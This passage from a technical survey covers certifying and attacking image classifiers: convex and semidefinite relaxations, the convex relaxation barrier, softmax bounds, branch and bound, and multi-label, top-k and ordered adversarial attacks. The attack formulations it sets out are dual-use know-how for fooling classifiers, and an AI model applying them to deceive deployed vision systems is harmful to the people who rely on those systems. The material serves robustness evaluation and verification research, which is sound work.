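The margin is therefore at least 1 − 0.3(x + 0.4) − 0.8(0.6 − x) = 0.4 + 0.5x. The smallest value of this bound on the interval is 0.2, at x = −0.4, which proves the image is safe. At a budget of 0.6, the bound's minimum falls to exactly zero at x = −0.5, the location of the nearest adversarial input. Unlike the linearised margin, the relaxed margin decreases as x decreases, because the triangles include the steep side of the network before x reaches it.

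Wong and Kolter trained networks to minimise the worst loss over the outer set. One convolutional MNIST network had a certified error of 5.8% at a maximum-norm budget of 0.1, so no attack within that budget can raise its test error above 5.8%. A concurrent method by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, which applies only to two-layer networks, reached a certified error of 35%. Wong and Kolter's certificate also provides a detector that flags every adversarial example within the budget, along with some harmless images. They say that scaling the method to ImageNet remains an open problem.

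### Products of activations and the semidefinite relaxation

The linear programme treats each ReLU separately. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, start from an exact description of the ReLU:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ a, h(h − a) = 0

The equation makes h equal to either 0 or a, and the inequalities make it the larger of the two. Only the equation is nonconvex. Raghunathan and colleagues introduce a separate variable for every product of two activations or inputs, which makes the equation linear in the new variables. They collect these variables in a matrix P. If each variable equals the product it represents, P equals vvᵀ for a single vector v, but this condition is also nonconvex. They therefore require only that P be positive semidefinite, meaning that wᵀPw ≥ 0 for every vector w. These matrices form a convex set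 that includes every matrix of the form vvᵀ.

The semidefinite relaxation in effect replaces each number with a vector and each product with a dot product. In the two-pixel network, it limits the rival's logit to (1 + √2)/2, or about 1.21, compared with 1.5 for the linear programme and a true maximum of 1. Since the true class has a logit of 1.3, the semidefinite relaxation certifies every image and the linear programme does not. The difference is largest at (1, 1), where the constraints on pixel products force the ReLU's output to its true value of 0.

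For an isolated ReLU, the triangle relaxation can be tighter than the semidefinite one. On [−1, 3], for example, the triangle allows an output of 0.75 at an input of 0, while the semidefinite constraints allow 0.87. The semidefinite relaxation's advantage comes from capturing interactions between variables, and it grows with the size of the network. Raghunathan and colleagues prove this for a network with one hidden layer whose weights are randomly +1 or −1. With d inputs and m hidden units, the linear programme's bound on the summed activations is at least md/2, while the semidefinite bound is, with high probability, at most a constant times m√d + d√m.

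The table compares several certificates on 1,000 MNIST test images at a maximum-norm budget of 0.1. The gradient certificate comes from earlier work by the same researchers and applies only to two-layer networks. The first row gives the error under projected gradient descent, and the other rows give the share of images without a certificate.

| | Trained with gradient certificate | Trained with linear programme | Adversarially trained |
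|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 15% | 18% | 9% |
| Semidefinite relaxation | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| Linear programme | 97% | 22% | 100% |
| Gradient certificate | 35% | 93% | – |

The linear programme and the gradient certificate are useful only on networks trained to suit them. A typical image caused 20% of the hidden units to switch in the network trained with the linear programme and 75% in the one trained with the gradient certificate, and each switch adds a triangle to the relaxation. The linear programme gave the second network a certified error of 97%, although its true error is between 15% and 20%, so an evaluator who took the certified error as a measure of robustness would have wrongly concluded that the network had almost none.

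The 100% figure for the adversarially trained network is partly due to crude values of ℓ and u. Raghunathan and colleagues computed them by interval arithmetic, which ignores all dependence between units, so that both relaxations would start from the same values. The semidefinite relaxation gave much better results from them.

It took about 25 minutes per image, compared with five for the linear programme, and standard solvers could not handle convolutional networks of useful size. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) has since added semidefinite reasoning to bound propagation, the layer-by-layer method described above. For a one-neuron network with n-dimensional inputs and L2 perturbations, its bound can be up to √n times tighter than that of ordinary bound propagation. The experiments include networks with 65,000 neurons and over two million parameters.

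### The barrier for layer-wise relaxations

By 2019 there were many ways to bound a ReLU with lines and many ways to solve the resulting problem. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues argue that most of them differ only in speed and in how closely they approach the same limit. This limit is the optimum found by using the tightest convex set around each non-linear layer separately, which for ReLUs means the triangles. They prove that the dual of the original, non-convex problem has the same optimum, although some researchers had hoped it would give a tighter bound.

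To test whether the limit matters in practice, they solved the linear programme exactly, including two programmes per hidden unit to compute its bounds ℓ and u. This took more than 22 CPU-years. For ten MNIST images per network, they compared the largest budget that each method could certify with the smallest adversarial perturbation that projected gradient descent found. On normally and adversarially trained networks, that perturbation was 1.5 to 5 times the certified budget. On CIFAR-10 it was 1.5 to 2 times as large. Solving the programme exactly closed little of the gap that Wong and Kolter's fast dual bound had left.

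Such a gap does not show whether the relaxation is too loose or the attack too weak. For MNIST, Salman and colleagues also ran the mixed-integer solver of Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake with a one-hour limit. This solver is exact if it finishes. The next table gives robust error, which is one minus robust accuracy. The solver's two figures are the share of images for which it found an adversarial example and the share it could not prove safe.

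| Training | Budget | Attack | Exact solver | Best layer-wise relaxation | Fast dual bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Normal | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 4.17% | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Adversarial, one hidden layer | 0.1 | 11.51% | 14.36–30.81% | 60.14% | 67.50% |
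| Linear programme | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| Linear programme | 0.2 | 33.85% | 36.33% | 37.50% | 41.67% |
| Linear programme | 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

In the first row, the relaxation and the attack are 16.4 points apart. Because the solver's upper figure is 13.48%, at least 12.9 of those points come from the relaxation. On the adversarially trained network at a budget of 0.03, the relaxation accounts for at least 4.3 points of the 5.9-point gap. So on these networks, the attack was much closer to the true value than the certificate was.

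Salman and colleagues do not think the barrier rules out certified training, because training can produce networks on which an otherwise loose relaxation is accurate, as in the last three rows. At budgets of 0.2 and 0.3, the best relaxation's bound is closer to the true error than the attack's is.

### How far attacks were from the true minimum

In the rows where the solver finished, its answer is the true robust error. Comparing the attack's results with it shows that projected gradient descent failed to find an existing adversarial example for 1.1% to 2.6% of images. On the adversarially trained network with one hidden layer, it failed for at least 2.9% of images, and possibly many more, because the solver ran out of time on a further 16%.

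These figures measure how often an attack failed at a fixed budget. Comparing an attack's perturbation with the smallest possible one requires a solver that minimises distance. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) used such a solver, but exact methods were then very slow. Raghunathan and colleagues put the time at several hours or more per example on a network with around 100 hidden units. Croce and Hein point out that mixed-integer methods for finding the smallest perturbation do not scale to large networks. In the 2017 comparison, on two small MNIST networks, Carlini and Wagner's attack came close to the true minimum on average but not on the worst images.

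All this evidence comes from small networks, mostly without deliberate or accidental gradient masking. It suggests that good attacks usually come close to the minimum when gradients are informative. It offers little support for extending that conclusion to large networks, for which no exact answer exists, and none for extending it to defences that make gradients useless.

### Several neurons together

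A natural way past the barrier is to put one convex set around several ReLUs at once. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) already suggested constraining groups of ReLUs jointly. In the two-pixel network, a modest version of the idea is enough. Mao and colleagues take the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's output together with all the inputs to its layer, including x_2. It contains one constraint that the triangle lacks:

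ReLU(x_1 − x_2) ≤ 1 − x_2

Adding x_2 to both sides limits the rival's logit to 1, which is exact.

Whether enough such constraints would always give the exact answer remained open until Mao and colleagues proved that they do not. Their argument allows the tightest possible convex set around each whole layer, however many neurons it has. Consider a network whose first layer can output only the points (u_1, u_2) of an L-shaped set. The set consists of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) and two spikes along the axes, which reach (2, 0) and (0, 2). Let the remaining layers compute

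|u_1 − 1| + |u_2 − 1|

The smallest value on the L-shaped set is 1. Any convex set that contains the ends of both spikes also contains their midpoint (1, 1), where the value is 0. Constraints on later layers cannot remove this point, because (1, 1) is a valid input to those layers. If the margin is this value minus 0.5, the network is always right by at least 0.5, but the relaxation still cannot rule out a misclassification. Scaling up the output weights makes the relaxation's error arbitrarily large.

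The result also holds for relaxations that treat several consecutive layers together. For any fixed fraction of the layers short of all of them, Mao and colleagues construct a network on which a relaxation covering that fraction gives an arbitrarily bad bound. They do this by separating the two halves of the example with layers that only copy their input. Sigmoid and tanh networks have the same limitation. Mao and colleagues therefore call it a universal convex barrier, whereas earlier work described a barrier for single neurons.

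They also prove two positive results. First, every network has an equivalent one that the tightest layer-wise relaxation bounds exactly, which is impossible with triangle relaxations alone. The construction has no direct use, because it adds units that clip the output to its exact range, which must already be known. The second result is more practical: if the inputs are divided into convex pieces that each stay convex through every layer, the relaxation is exact on each piece. This never takes more pieces than a single-neuron relaxation does, and sometimes takes exponentially fewer.

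The barrier means that no convex relaxation, however elaborate, can settle every case without splitting the problem into subproblems. Because it concerns the worst network that one can construct, it does not show how large the error is on trained networks, where joint constraints have tightened the bounds in practice.

### Constraints on the probabilities themselves

For a question about the predicted class, a relaxation can stop at the logits. Some conditions involve the probabilities, and the softmax then needs a relaxation too. Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, a separate paper from the one on local linearity, consider a weighted sum of probabilities that must stay below a threshold for every perturbed image:

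Σ_j d_j p_j ≤ τ

In their CIFAR-10 example, d_j is the semantic distance between class j and the true class, so confusing a truck with a ship costs less than confusing it with a frog. All the probabilities have the same positive denominator. Multiplying by it gives

Σ_j (d_j − τ) exp(z_j) ≤ 0

The evaluator maximises the left side over the relaxed network. An exponential with a negative coefficient is concave and can be left as it is. One with a positive coefficient is convex and has to be replaced by an upper bound. Qin and colleagues use the chord between its values at the two ends of the logit's range. The chord is accurate only if the range is short. It is 1.54 times the true exponential at the centre of [−1, 1] and about 10 times at the centre of [−3, 3].

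Setting d_t = 1 and the other weights to 0 turns the condition into a limit on a single target's probability. An evaluator can use it to show, for example, that no attack reaches p_t = 0.6. The chord is unnecessary in this case because the attacker's condition, a floor on p_t, is convex in the logits and can go directly into the relaxed problem. With three or more classes, chords or something similar are needed to prove that the true class's probability never falls below a ceiling set by the attacker.

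With a semantic threshold of 0.23, Qin and colleagues verified a share of CIFAR-10 images within 0.9 percentage points of the share that a gradient attack failed to break, at every budget up to 6/255. For a condition on the expected error in the sum of two handwritten digits, the gap was below 1.5 points at 2/255 but about 13 at 6/255. They suspect that the products of probabilities in that condition widened the gap. The small gaps are also partly due to the networks, which they had trained with Wong and Kolter's method.

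### Convex and concave bounds on the softmax

Clearing the denominator does not help when the probabilities feed into further calculations. An ensemble averages the probabilities of several networks, and a transformer uses softmax functions inside its attention layers, which weight different parts of the input. Wei, Wu and colleagues therefore bound the softmax output itself in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023). A convex solver needs a convex lower bound and a concave upper bound so that the points between them form a convex set.

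Their best upper bound starts from the fact that log p_1 is a concave function of the logits. Suppose that ranges for the logits limit p_1 to values between p_low and p_high. Then r = log p_1 lies between log p_low and log p_high, and p_1 = exp(r) lies below the chord of the exponential over that interval:

p_1 ≤ p_low + (p_high − p_low) · (log p_1 − log p_low) / (log p_high − log p_low)

The right side is a constant plus a positive multiple of log p_1, so it is concave in the logits.

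For the lower bound, Wei and colleagues replace the denominator of the softmax with the sum of the chords, S(z), which is linear in the logits and never smaller than the original denominator. This gives p_1 ≥ exp(z_1)/S(z). The bound is convex because its logarithm, z_1 − log S(z), is convex, and the exponential of a convex function is convex. With two classes, they use a tighter bound, an exponential curve that passes through p_high and p_low at the two ends of the range.

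An example with two classes whose logits differ by at most 2 in either direction shows the size of the improvement. When the logits are equal, the true probability is 0.5. The exponential-reciprocal bounds, also by Wei and colleagues, split the softmax into a sum of exponentials and a reciprocal, as the earlier linear bounds do.

| Bounds | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier linear bounds | 0.21 | 0.91 |
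| Exponential-reciprocal | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| Logarithmic | 0.32 | 0.67 |

Wei and colleagues prove that the logarithmic upper bound is at least as tight as the exponential-reciprocal one. They prove the same for the lower bounds only when there are two classes. With more classes, the exponential-reciprocal lower bound is occasionally tighter.

The bounds were tested on three MNIST networks with attention layers. Bound propagation requires linear bounds, so the tests used tangent planes to the new bounds. The table shows the share of 500 test images certified in the maximum norm, using a variant of the logarithmic lower bound in which every logit is measured relative to the largest one.

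| Network | Accuracy | Budget | Earlier linear bounds | Logarithmic, variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 89.2% | 4/256 | 74.0% | 84.0% |
| Small | 89.2% | 6/256 | 61.2% | 76.4% |
| Medium | 98.2% | 4/256 | 60.0% | 84.6% |
| Medium | 98.2% | 6/256 | 11.0% | 46.0% |
| Large | 99% | 4/256 | 42.0% | 70.8% |
| Large | 99% | 6/256 | 1.6% | 11.6% |

The last two columns cover the same networks, yet the medium network's certified accuracy at 6/256 more than quadrupled from one to the next. Wei and colleagues attribute the gain to linearising once, at the end, instead of at every step of the decomposition. For a transformer that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, the gain was at most about two percentage points.

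The ensemble experiments tested how bad the uncertainty estimates of five networks could become under attack. One measure was the negative log-likelihood, −log p_y, averaged over 100 test images. On MNIST, it was 0.105 without perturbation. At a budget of 2/256, the upper bound on its worst value fell from 0.265 with the linear bounds to 0.251 with the logarithmic ones. On CIFAR-10, the unperturbed value was 1.538, and the best new bounds lowered the upper bound from 2.118 to 2.014. These gains of about 5% took five to eight times as much computation. Much of the remaining looseness probably comes from the triangle relaxations in the hidden layers, which better softmax bounds leave unchanged.

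### Using a relaxation to find an attack

A relaxed solution includes an input, and the evaluator can run the real network on it. In the one-dimensional example with a budget of 0.7, the relaxed margin is smallest at x = −0.6. The network's true margin there is −0.2, so this input is an adversarial example. An attack that follows the gradient from 0.1 moves right, reaches the edge of the budget at 0.8 and fails.

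Branch and bound combines this check with a search that can settle every case:

1. Compute the relaxation's lower bound on the margin. If it is positive, no adversarial example exists in this part of the problem.
2. Otherwise, run the real network on the relaxed solution's input. If the network is wrong, stop, because this is an adversarial example.
3. If the network is right, choose an unstable ReLU and split the problem into two, one for each sign of its input. The ReLU is linear in both parts, so its triangle disappears.

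The verifier in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) searches for counterexamples in this way. In the two-pixel network, one split is enough to show that the rival's logit cannot exceed 1, because the logit equals x_1 when x_1 ≥ x_2 and x_2 otherwise. In general, the number of parts can double with every unstable ReLU, until each part lies within a single linear region.

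The relaxed input is more likely to be a real adversarial example if the relaxed activations are close to the true ones, so *PEREGRiNN* (2020) adds a penalty to the objective for the difference between each neuron's output and its relaxation. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues developed an attack on ReLU networks based on branch and bound (cited in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, 2025).

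*On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan, 2019) avoids the search by allowing a larger perturbation. Its method either certifies that no adversarial example exists within the maximum-norm budget δ or returns a real one within γδ, where γ is at least 1. For a linear classifier γ is 1, because the fast gradient sign step is exact. The main result covers two-class classifiers whose score is a quadratic polynomial of the n input coordinates.

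Let q(δ_1, …, δ_n) be the rival's lead after a perturbation. Awasthi and colleagues replace every δ_i by a vector u_i of length at most δ and every product δ_i δ_j by a dot product, as in the semidefinite relaxation above. A fixed unit vector u_0 stands for the number 1. If the relaxed maximum is negative, it certifies the image. If it is positive, they turn the vectors back into numbers at random:

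δ_i = u_i · u_0 + u_i · ζ

where ζ is a random Gaussian vector perpendicular to u_0. With this choice, the expected value of δ_i δ_j is exactly u_i · u_j. The expected value of q therefore equals the relaxed maximum, which is at least the true one. A quadratic function of Gaussian variables reaches its own average with at least some fixed probability, so a few draws suffice. The drawback is that a Gaussian variable can be large. Among n coordinates, the largest is typically around √(log n) times δ, which gives a γ of that order. For a CIFAR-10 image, √(log n) is about 2.8, and a constant factor comes on top.

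The margin 1 − t² from the previous section, whose gradient at the input is zero, shows both outcomes. The rival's lead is t² − 1, and its relaxed maximum is δ² − 1. At δ = 0.9 this maximum is −0.19, which is a correct certificate. At δ = 1.1 it is 0.21, so there is no certificate. If u_1 is perpendicular to u_0, the sampled perturbation is then 1.1 times a standard Gaussian number. About 36% of draws fool the classifier, but most of these are longer than 1.1 and so lie outside the original budget.

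This method has a known limit on how far apart its two answers can be, whereas the triangle relaxation can be wrong by any amount. Awasthi and colleagues think a factor much better than √(log n) is unlikely for quadratic classifiers, because it would improve on the best known algorithm for a well-studied problem in combinatorial optimisation. They also use a semidefinite programme to attack two-layer ReLU networks, and compare it with projected gradient descent on MNIST.

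## Constraints on several class probabilities at once, 2018 to 2026

An attack on an ordinary classifier needs only one wrong class to score higher than the true class. Other attacks must satisfy several conditions at once. For example, a multi-label classifier predicts separately whether each label applies, so it can tag one street scene with "person", "car" and "dog", and an attacker may want to remove "person" without changing the other labels. Such a classifier usually converts each label's logit z_i into a probability with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−z_i)), instead of a softmax, so the probabilities don't have to sum to 1. It reports a label if the probability is at least 0.5, which happens when z_i ≥ 0.

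### Switching some labels and keeping others

Song, Jin and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Label Adversarial Perturbations*, let the attacker choose a set A of labels to switch and a set B of labels to keep. With y_i = 1 for a label that is present and −1 for one that is absent, the problem is

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to

y_i z_i(x + δ) ≤ 0 for every label i in A

y_i z_i(x + δ) ≥ 0 for every label i in B

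Each condition defines a half-space in the logits, and the attacker must satisfy all of them, so the feasible set is convex in the logits and does not need to be split into cases.

Their multi-label version of DeepFool linearises every condition at the current image, which gives a system of inequalities Pᵀδ ≤ q with one column of P per label. It then replaces the inequalities with equations and takes the shortest solution:

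δ = P(PᵀP)⁻¹q

Images have far more pixels than labels, so the equations normally have many solutions. The attack recomputes the gradients and repeats the process up to 20 times. It keeps the image that meets the most conditions, or the one with the smaller perturbation if two images tie. Song and colleagues warn that the attack may not converge.

Replacing inequalities with equations can make the perturbation larger than necessary. Suppose the label to remove has logit 1 and gradient (1, 0), and the label to keep has logit 3 and gradient (0, 1). The perturbation (−1, 0) satisfies both inequalities and leaves the second logit at 3. The equations require both logits to be exactly zero, so the attack returns (−1, −3), which is more than three times as long and lowers the second logit to the threshold below which that label would also be removed.

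Song and colleagues also write the conditions for a network with sigmoid outputs in terms of probabilities, so saturation distorts the step. If a label has a logit of 6, its logit must fall by 6 to bring the probability down to 0.5, but linearising the probability gives a fall of about 202.

The experiments used photographs with 20 possible labels (PASCAL VOC 2007). The attacker tried either to switch two labels and keep the other 18, or to switch all 20. Distortion is the root-mean-square change in pixel values on the 0 to 255 scale, and a failed change is a label that the attacker tried to switch but did not.

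| Attack | Distortion, two labels | Failed changes | Distortion, all labels | Failed changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 5.9 | 90% | 9.8 | 94% |
| Multi-label DeepFool | 11.1 | 71% | 19.2 | 92% |
| Multi-label Carlini and Wagner | 2.4 | 5% | 9.2 | 55% |

Song and colleagues attribute DeepFool's large perturbations to the difficulty of satisfying several linear constraints jointly, but that can't be the whole explanation. On the 2012 version of the dataset, the multi-label Carlini and Wagner attack, which adds a penalty for each unmet condition, failed in only 5% of cases when it had to switch all 20 labels. The conditions were therefore nearly always compatible, yet DeepFool failed in 91% of cases. The equations and the saturated probabilities probably caused much of DeepFool's poor performance. The penalty attack also used far more computation, with ten penalty weights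 and up to 1,000 steps for each.

### A linear programme over pixels

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Multi-label Adversarial Examples by Linear Programming*, keep the inequalities and minimise the maximum norm. Their method, MLA-LP, works with a loss ℓ_j for each label j, measured against the answer that the attacker wants. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Showing Many Labels in Multi-label Classification Models*, write out the programme, which in this notation is

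minimise s subject to

−s ≤ δ_i ≤ s for every pixel value i

ℓ_j(x) + ∇ℓ_j(x) · δ ≤ t_j for every label j

The variables are the pixel changes δ_i and their largest absolute value s. The constant t_j is the loss of label j at its decision threshold. For a 448 × 448 colour image, the size Liu and colleagues used, the problem has 602,113 variables, about 1.2 million bounds and one further inequality per label.

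The programme lets the scores of labels that are already as the attacker wants them vary within limits, so it avoids the waste of multi-label DeepFool's equations. Linearising a loss can still make those limits inaccurate. With cross-entropy, if a label to be kept has a logit of 6, the logit could fall by 279 before the linearised loss reached its threshold, although the classifier stops predicting the label after a fall of 6. Zhou and colleagues report that their attack performs competitively with earlier ones and produces significantly smaller distortions.

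Liu and colleagues tested nine attacks on the harder task of making a classifier report as many labels as possible. The table gives success rates for one of their models, ML-GCN, on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with 80 labels. The images had 1.6 correct labels on average.

| Labels that must appear | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 17 | 33 | 65 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 4.4% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
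| Multi-label DeepFool | 51.3% | 9.7% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Linear programme | 80.7% | 50.0% | 15.6% | 1.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Projected gradient descent | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 68.3% |
| Multi-label Carlini and Wagner | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

An attacker can nearly always make this model show all 80 labels, but an evaluator who relied on either linearised attack would conclude that it almost never shows nine.

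The test disadvantages attacks that treat every label as a constraint. Liu and colleagues set all 80 labels as the target even when two would count as success, so the linear programme had to satisfy 80 inequalities, where a less computationally demanding programme could have chosen the two easiest labels. The attacks' perturbations also differ in size. Liu and colleagues describe the linear programme as unable to carry out the attack from the five-label level on, but on the other COCO model it succeeded for 35.5% of images at five labels and 13.5% at nine.

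### When the constraints pull against each other

Labels such as "car" and "vehicle" tend to depend on the same pixels. Suppose an attacker wants to remove a label with logit 1 and gradient (1, 0). If this is the only constraint, the smallest perturbation is (−1, 0). Suppose the attacker must also keep a second label, with logit 0.5 and gradient (1, 0.1). Changing the first pixel by −1 lowers the second label's logit to −0.5, so the second pixel must rise by 5 to bring it back to 0. The smallest perturbation is then (−1, 5), which is impossible if pixel values run from 0 to 1. If the two gradients were parallel, no perturbation of any size would satisfy both linearised constraints.

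When the gradients are linearly independent, as is likely with many more pixels than labels, a perturbation of unlimited size can always satisfy the linearised conditions. Conditions that conflict then require a very large perturbation, and the problem becomes infeasible only when it includes a budget or pixel limits. Even then, a perturbation within those limits may achieve the desired change in the real network, because the gradients can differ a short distance from the point of linearisation.

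Mahmood and Elhamifar (2024), in *Semantic-Aware Multi-Label Adversarial Attacks*, measured such conflicts on OpenImages, which has 9,600 labels. They added a loss for switching the target labels to a loss for keeping the others, and found that the two gradients often pointed in nearly opposite directions. Their own attack replaces the second loss with one constraint. If h is the gradient of the total loss on the labels to be kept, the perturbation must satisfy

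h · δ = 0

so that, to first order, the total doesn't change. The attack enforces this by subtracting from each step its component along h. This is a much weaker requirement than one inequality per label, since one label's loss can rise while another's falls.

For the maximum norm, they project the sign of the target loss's gradient in this way and rescale the result to the budget ε. They present this as the solution of the linearised problem, but it is not always the best step. With a target gradient of (3, 1, 1) and h = (1, 1, 0), their formula gives ε(0, 0, 1), which raises the target loss by ε. The step ε(1, −1, 1) meets the same constraint and raises the loss by 3ε.

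The attack also changes which labels belong to the target. Removing "vehicle" while leaving "car" would look suspicious, so the attack uses a graph of word meanings to find the related labels that must change too. This prevents some conflicts, because labels with similar gradients now change together.

The next table compares attacks on one target label with a budget of 0.01 on a 0 to 1 pixel scale. NUS-WIDE is a collection of web images, and ML-Decoder is an attention-based classifier. "Flipped" is the share of semantically unrelated labels that changed in successful attacks.

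| Attack | Success, ML-GCN on VOC | Flipped | Success, ML-Decoder on NUS-WIDE | Flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target loss only | 100.0% | 4.9% | 98.8% | 4.1% |
| Both losses added | 99.9% | 3.0% | 73.6% | 1.0% |
| Linear programme | 56.1% | 0.1% | 13.3% | 0.0% |
| Projected gradient | 100.0% | 2.7% | 95.1% | 1.1% |

The linear programme seldom succeeds, but when it does, it changes almost none of the other labels. Mahmood and Elhamifar explain that it can fail because its feasible region may be empty. On OpenImages, it did not converge. The projection succeeds far more often, partly because its requirements are less demanding, and it flips about as many unrelated labels as adding the two losses does.

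For attacks that work on any image, a further problem is that each of the 2ⁿ subsets of n labels could need its own perturbation. Mahmood and Elhamifar (2025), in *Compositional Targeted Multi-Label Universal Perturbations*, learn one perturbation u_i per label and add up those for the labels to be switched. They train each u_i to switch its label even when other labels' perturbations are added with weights between 0 and 1. In effect, they look for a convex cone of perturbations for each label and attack several labels from the region where their cones overlap. With 25 labels, there are 53,130 sets of five, and this method needs only 25 perturbations instead of one for each set. Nothing guarantees that the real adversarial regions contain such cones. *MLA-CoE* (2026) does not require gradients and searches for multi-label attacks with an evolutionary algorithm that uses only the output labels.

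### Replacing the top k labels

Many image-tagging systems return a fixed number of labels, the k with the highest scores. Hu, Ke and colleagues (2021), in *TkML-AP*, attack this list. In the targeted version, the attacker picks a set T of k wrong labels that should fill it. Their loss is

(sum of the k largest scores) − (sum of the scores of the labels in T)

The loss is zero when the labels in T have the k highest scores, apart from ties, and positive otherwise. If labels 1 to 4 have scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2 and the attacker wants labels 2 and 3 on top, the loss is the sum of the two highest scores minus the sum of the scores for labels 2 and 3, which is 1.6 − 1.1 = 0.5.

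The sum of the k largest scores is convex because it is the largest of many linear functions, one for each choice of k labels. Subtracting a linear function keeps it convex. To avoid sorting, Hu and colleagues use an equivalent form with a movable cut-off λ:

min over λ of Σ_{j in T} max(λ − f_j, 0) + Σ_{j not in T} max(f_j − λ, 0)

where f_j is the score of label j. In the example, λ = 0.7 gives 0 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.5 again. The loss is convex in the scores, but not in the image, and gradient descent on the pixels can still get stuck. The scores here lie between 0 and 1, typically after a sigmoid, so the loss isn't convex in the logits either. Applying it to the logits would keep the same ranking and avoid saturation.

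Hu and colleagues compared it with a loss that uses only the gap between the highest score outside T and the lowest score inside T. The target labels were either chosen at random or were those with the lowest original scores.

| Targets | k | VOC 2012, gap | VOC 2012, sum | COCO, gap | COCO, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3 | 86.0% | 89.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Random | 5 | 77.9% | 83.7% | 96.5% | 97.8% |
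| Random | 10 | 67.7% | 76.4% | 84.2% | 94.5% |
| Lowest | 3 | 68.0% | 75.8% | 90.0% | 91.4% |
| Lowest | 5 | 53.3% | 66.6% | 81.8% | 87.2% |
| Lowest | 10 | 39.1% | 57.0% | 59.0% | 73.1% |

The advantage grows with k. A likely reason is that the sum's gradient involves every misplaced label, while the gap's gradient involves only two labels at a time. Convexity does not explain the advantage, because the gap is also a convex function of the scores. The success rates may be too high. As printed, their formula checks whether the list still agrees with the true labels, so an attack could count as a success without placing all k targets.

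In the untargeted version, the true labels only have to leave the top-k list. This condition is not convex in the scores, since any k wrong labels may fill it. Splitting by case, as in ordinary misclassification, is impractical because there are about 8 trillion cases with 1,000 classes, one true label and k = 5. Hu and colleagues instead minimise a convex upper bound on the amount by which the condition fails. The bound reaches zero only when the true labels rank last. Requiring zero would therefore be a very strict restriction, so the attack stops as soon as the true labels leave the list.

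On COCO, it succeeded on every image for k = 3, 5 and 10. An adaptation of kFool, which extends DeepFool's linearisation to the top k, succeeded on 61% to 68% of images and needed perturbations 11 to 28 times larger. Because of early stopping, perturbations made for the top three fooled a top-five list for only 26.5% of the COCO images. *GSBA$^K$* (2025) attacks top-K predictions using only the classifier's output probabilities.

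### A required order

An attacker may also want to fix the order of the first K classes. Paniagua, Grainger and Wu (2023), in *QuadAttacK*, give the example of five classes in which the first three should be 2, 3 and 1. This takes four inequalities:

z_2 > z_3, z_3 > z_1, z_1 > z_4, z_1 > z_5

Classes 4 and 5 can be in either order. With C classes, an ordered attack always has C − 1 such inequalities. In matrix form they are Dz > 0, where each row of D contains a 1, a −1 and zeros. The first row here is (0, 1, −1, 0, 0).

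Earlier ordered attacks used surrogate losses. In one of them, adversarial distillation, the attacker designs a full probability distribution with the desired order and pulls the softmax output towards it. Paniagua and colleagues object that such a distribution also fixes the order of the classes the attacker doesn't care about.

QuadAttacK uses the fact that the last layer of most classifiers is linear. If v is the vector of features entering that layer, the logits are z = Av + b, and each iteration has two steps:

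1. Find the feature vector v′ closest to the current v that satisfies D(Av′ + b) ≥ 0.2. The constant 0.2 keeps the solution off the boundary.
2. Take one gradient step on the pixels to reduce the distance between the image's features and v′, with a penalty on the size of the perturbation, and clip the pixels to their valid range.

The first step is a quadratic programme with linear constraints, so a solver can find its global optimum. Suppose, for simplicity, that the features are the logits themselves and that their current values are (1, 4, 3.5, 5, 2). The classifier's order is then 4, 2, 3, 5, 1. Classes 2 and 3 are already in the right order, but class 1 is behind both class 4 and class 5, so z_1 > z_4 and z_1 > z_5 are broken. The closest solution moves the logits of classes 1 and 4 towards each other until they differ by 0.2 in the other direction, which also puts class 1 ahead of class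 5:

v′ = (3.1, 4, 3.5, 2.9, 2)

The other logits do not change, and the order becomes 2, 3, 1, 4, 5. The loss that extends Carlini and Wagner's margin to ordered attacks would also raise the logits of classes 2 and 3, although their relative order is already correct.

The second step contains all the non-convexity. The features are free variables in the programme, but the attacker controls only pixels. If the feature extractor gave every image a fourth feature exactly 4 larger than its first, class 1 could not be ahead of class 4 for any image, but the programme would still return the same v′.

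In feature space, the programme is a relaxation because it includes feature vectors that no image produces. If the constant 0.2 is set to zero, the programme's optimum at the original image is a lower bound on how far the features must move. Turning that into a bound on the perturbation would require a limit on how fast the features can change with the image, the quantity that made Hein and Andriushchenko's guarantee hard to compute.

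Paniagua and colleagues tested 1,000 ImageNet images, each with five random lists of targets. The table gives average success rates after 60 steps. ViT-B and DeiT-S are transformers.

| Network | Adversarial distillation, K = 10 | QuadAttacK, K = 10 | QuadAttacK, K = 15 | QuadAttacK, K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 10.0% | 99.8% | 94.0% | 25.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 51.1% | 99.6% | 98.5% | 91.8% |
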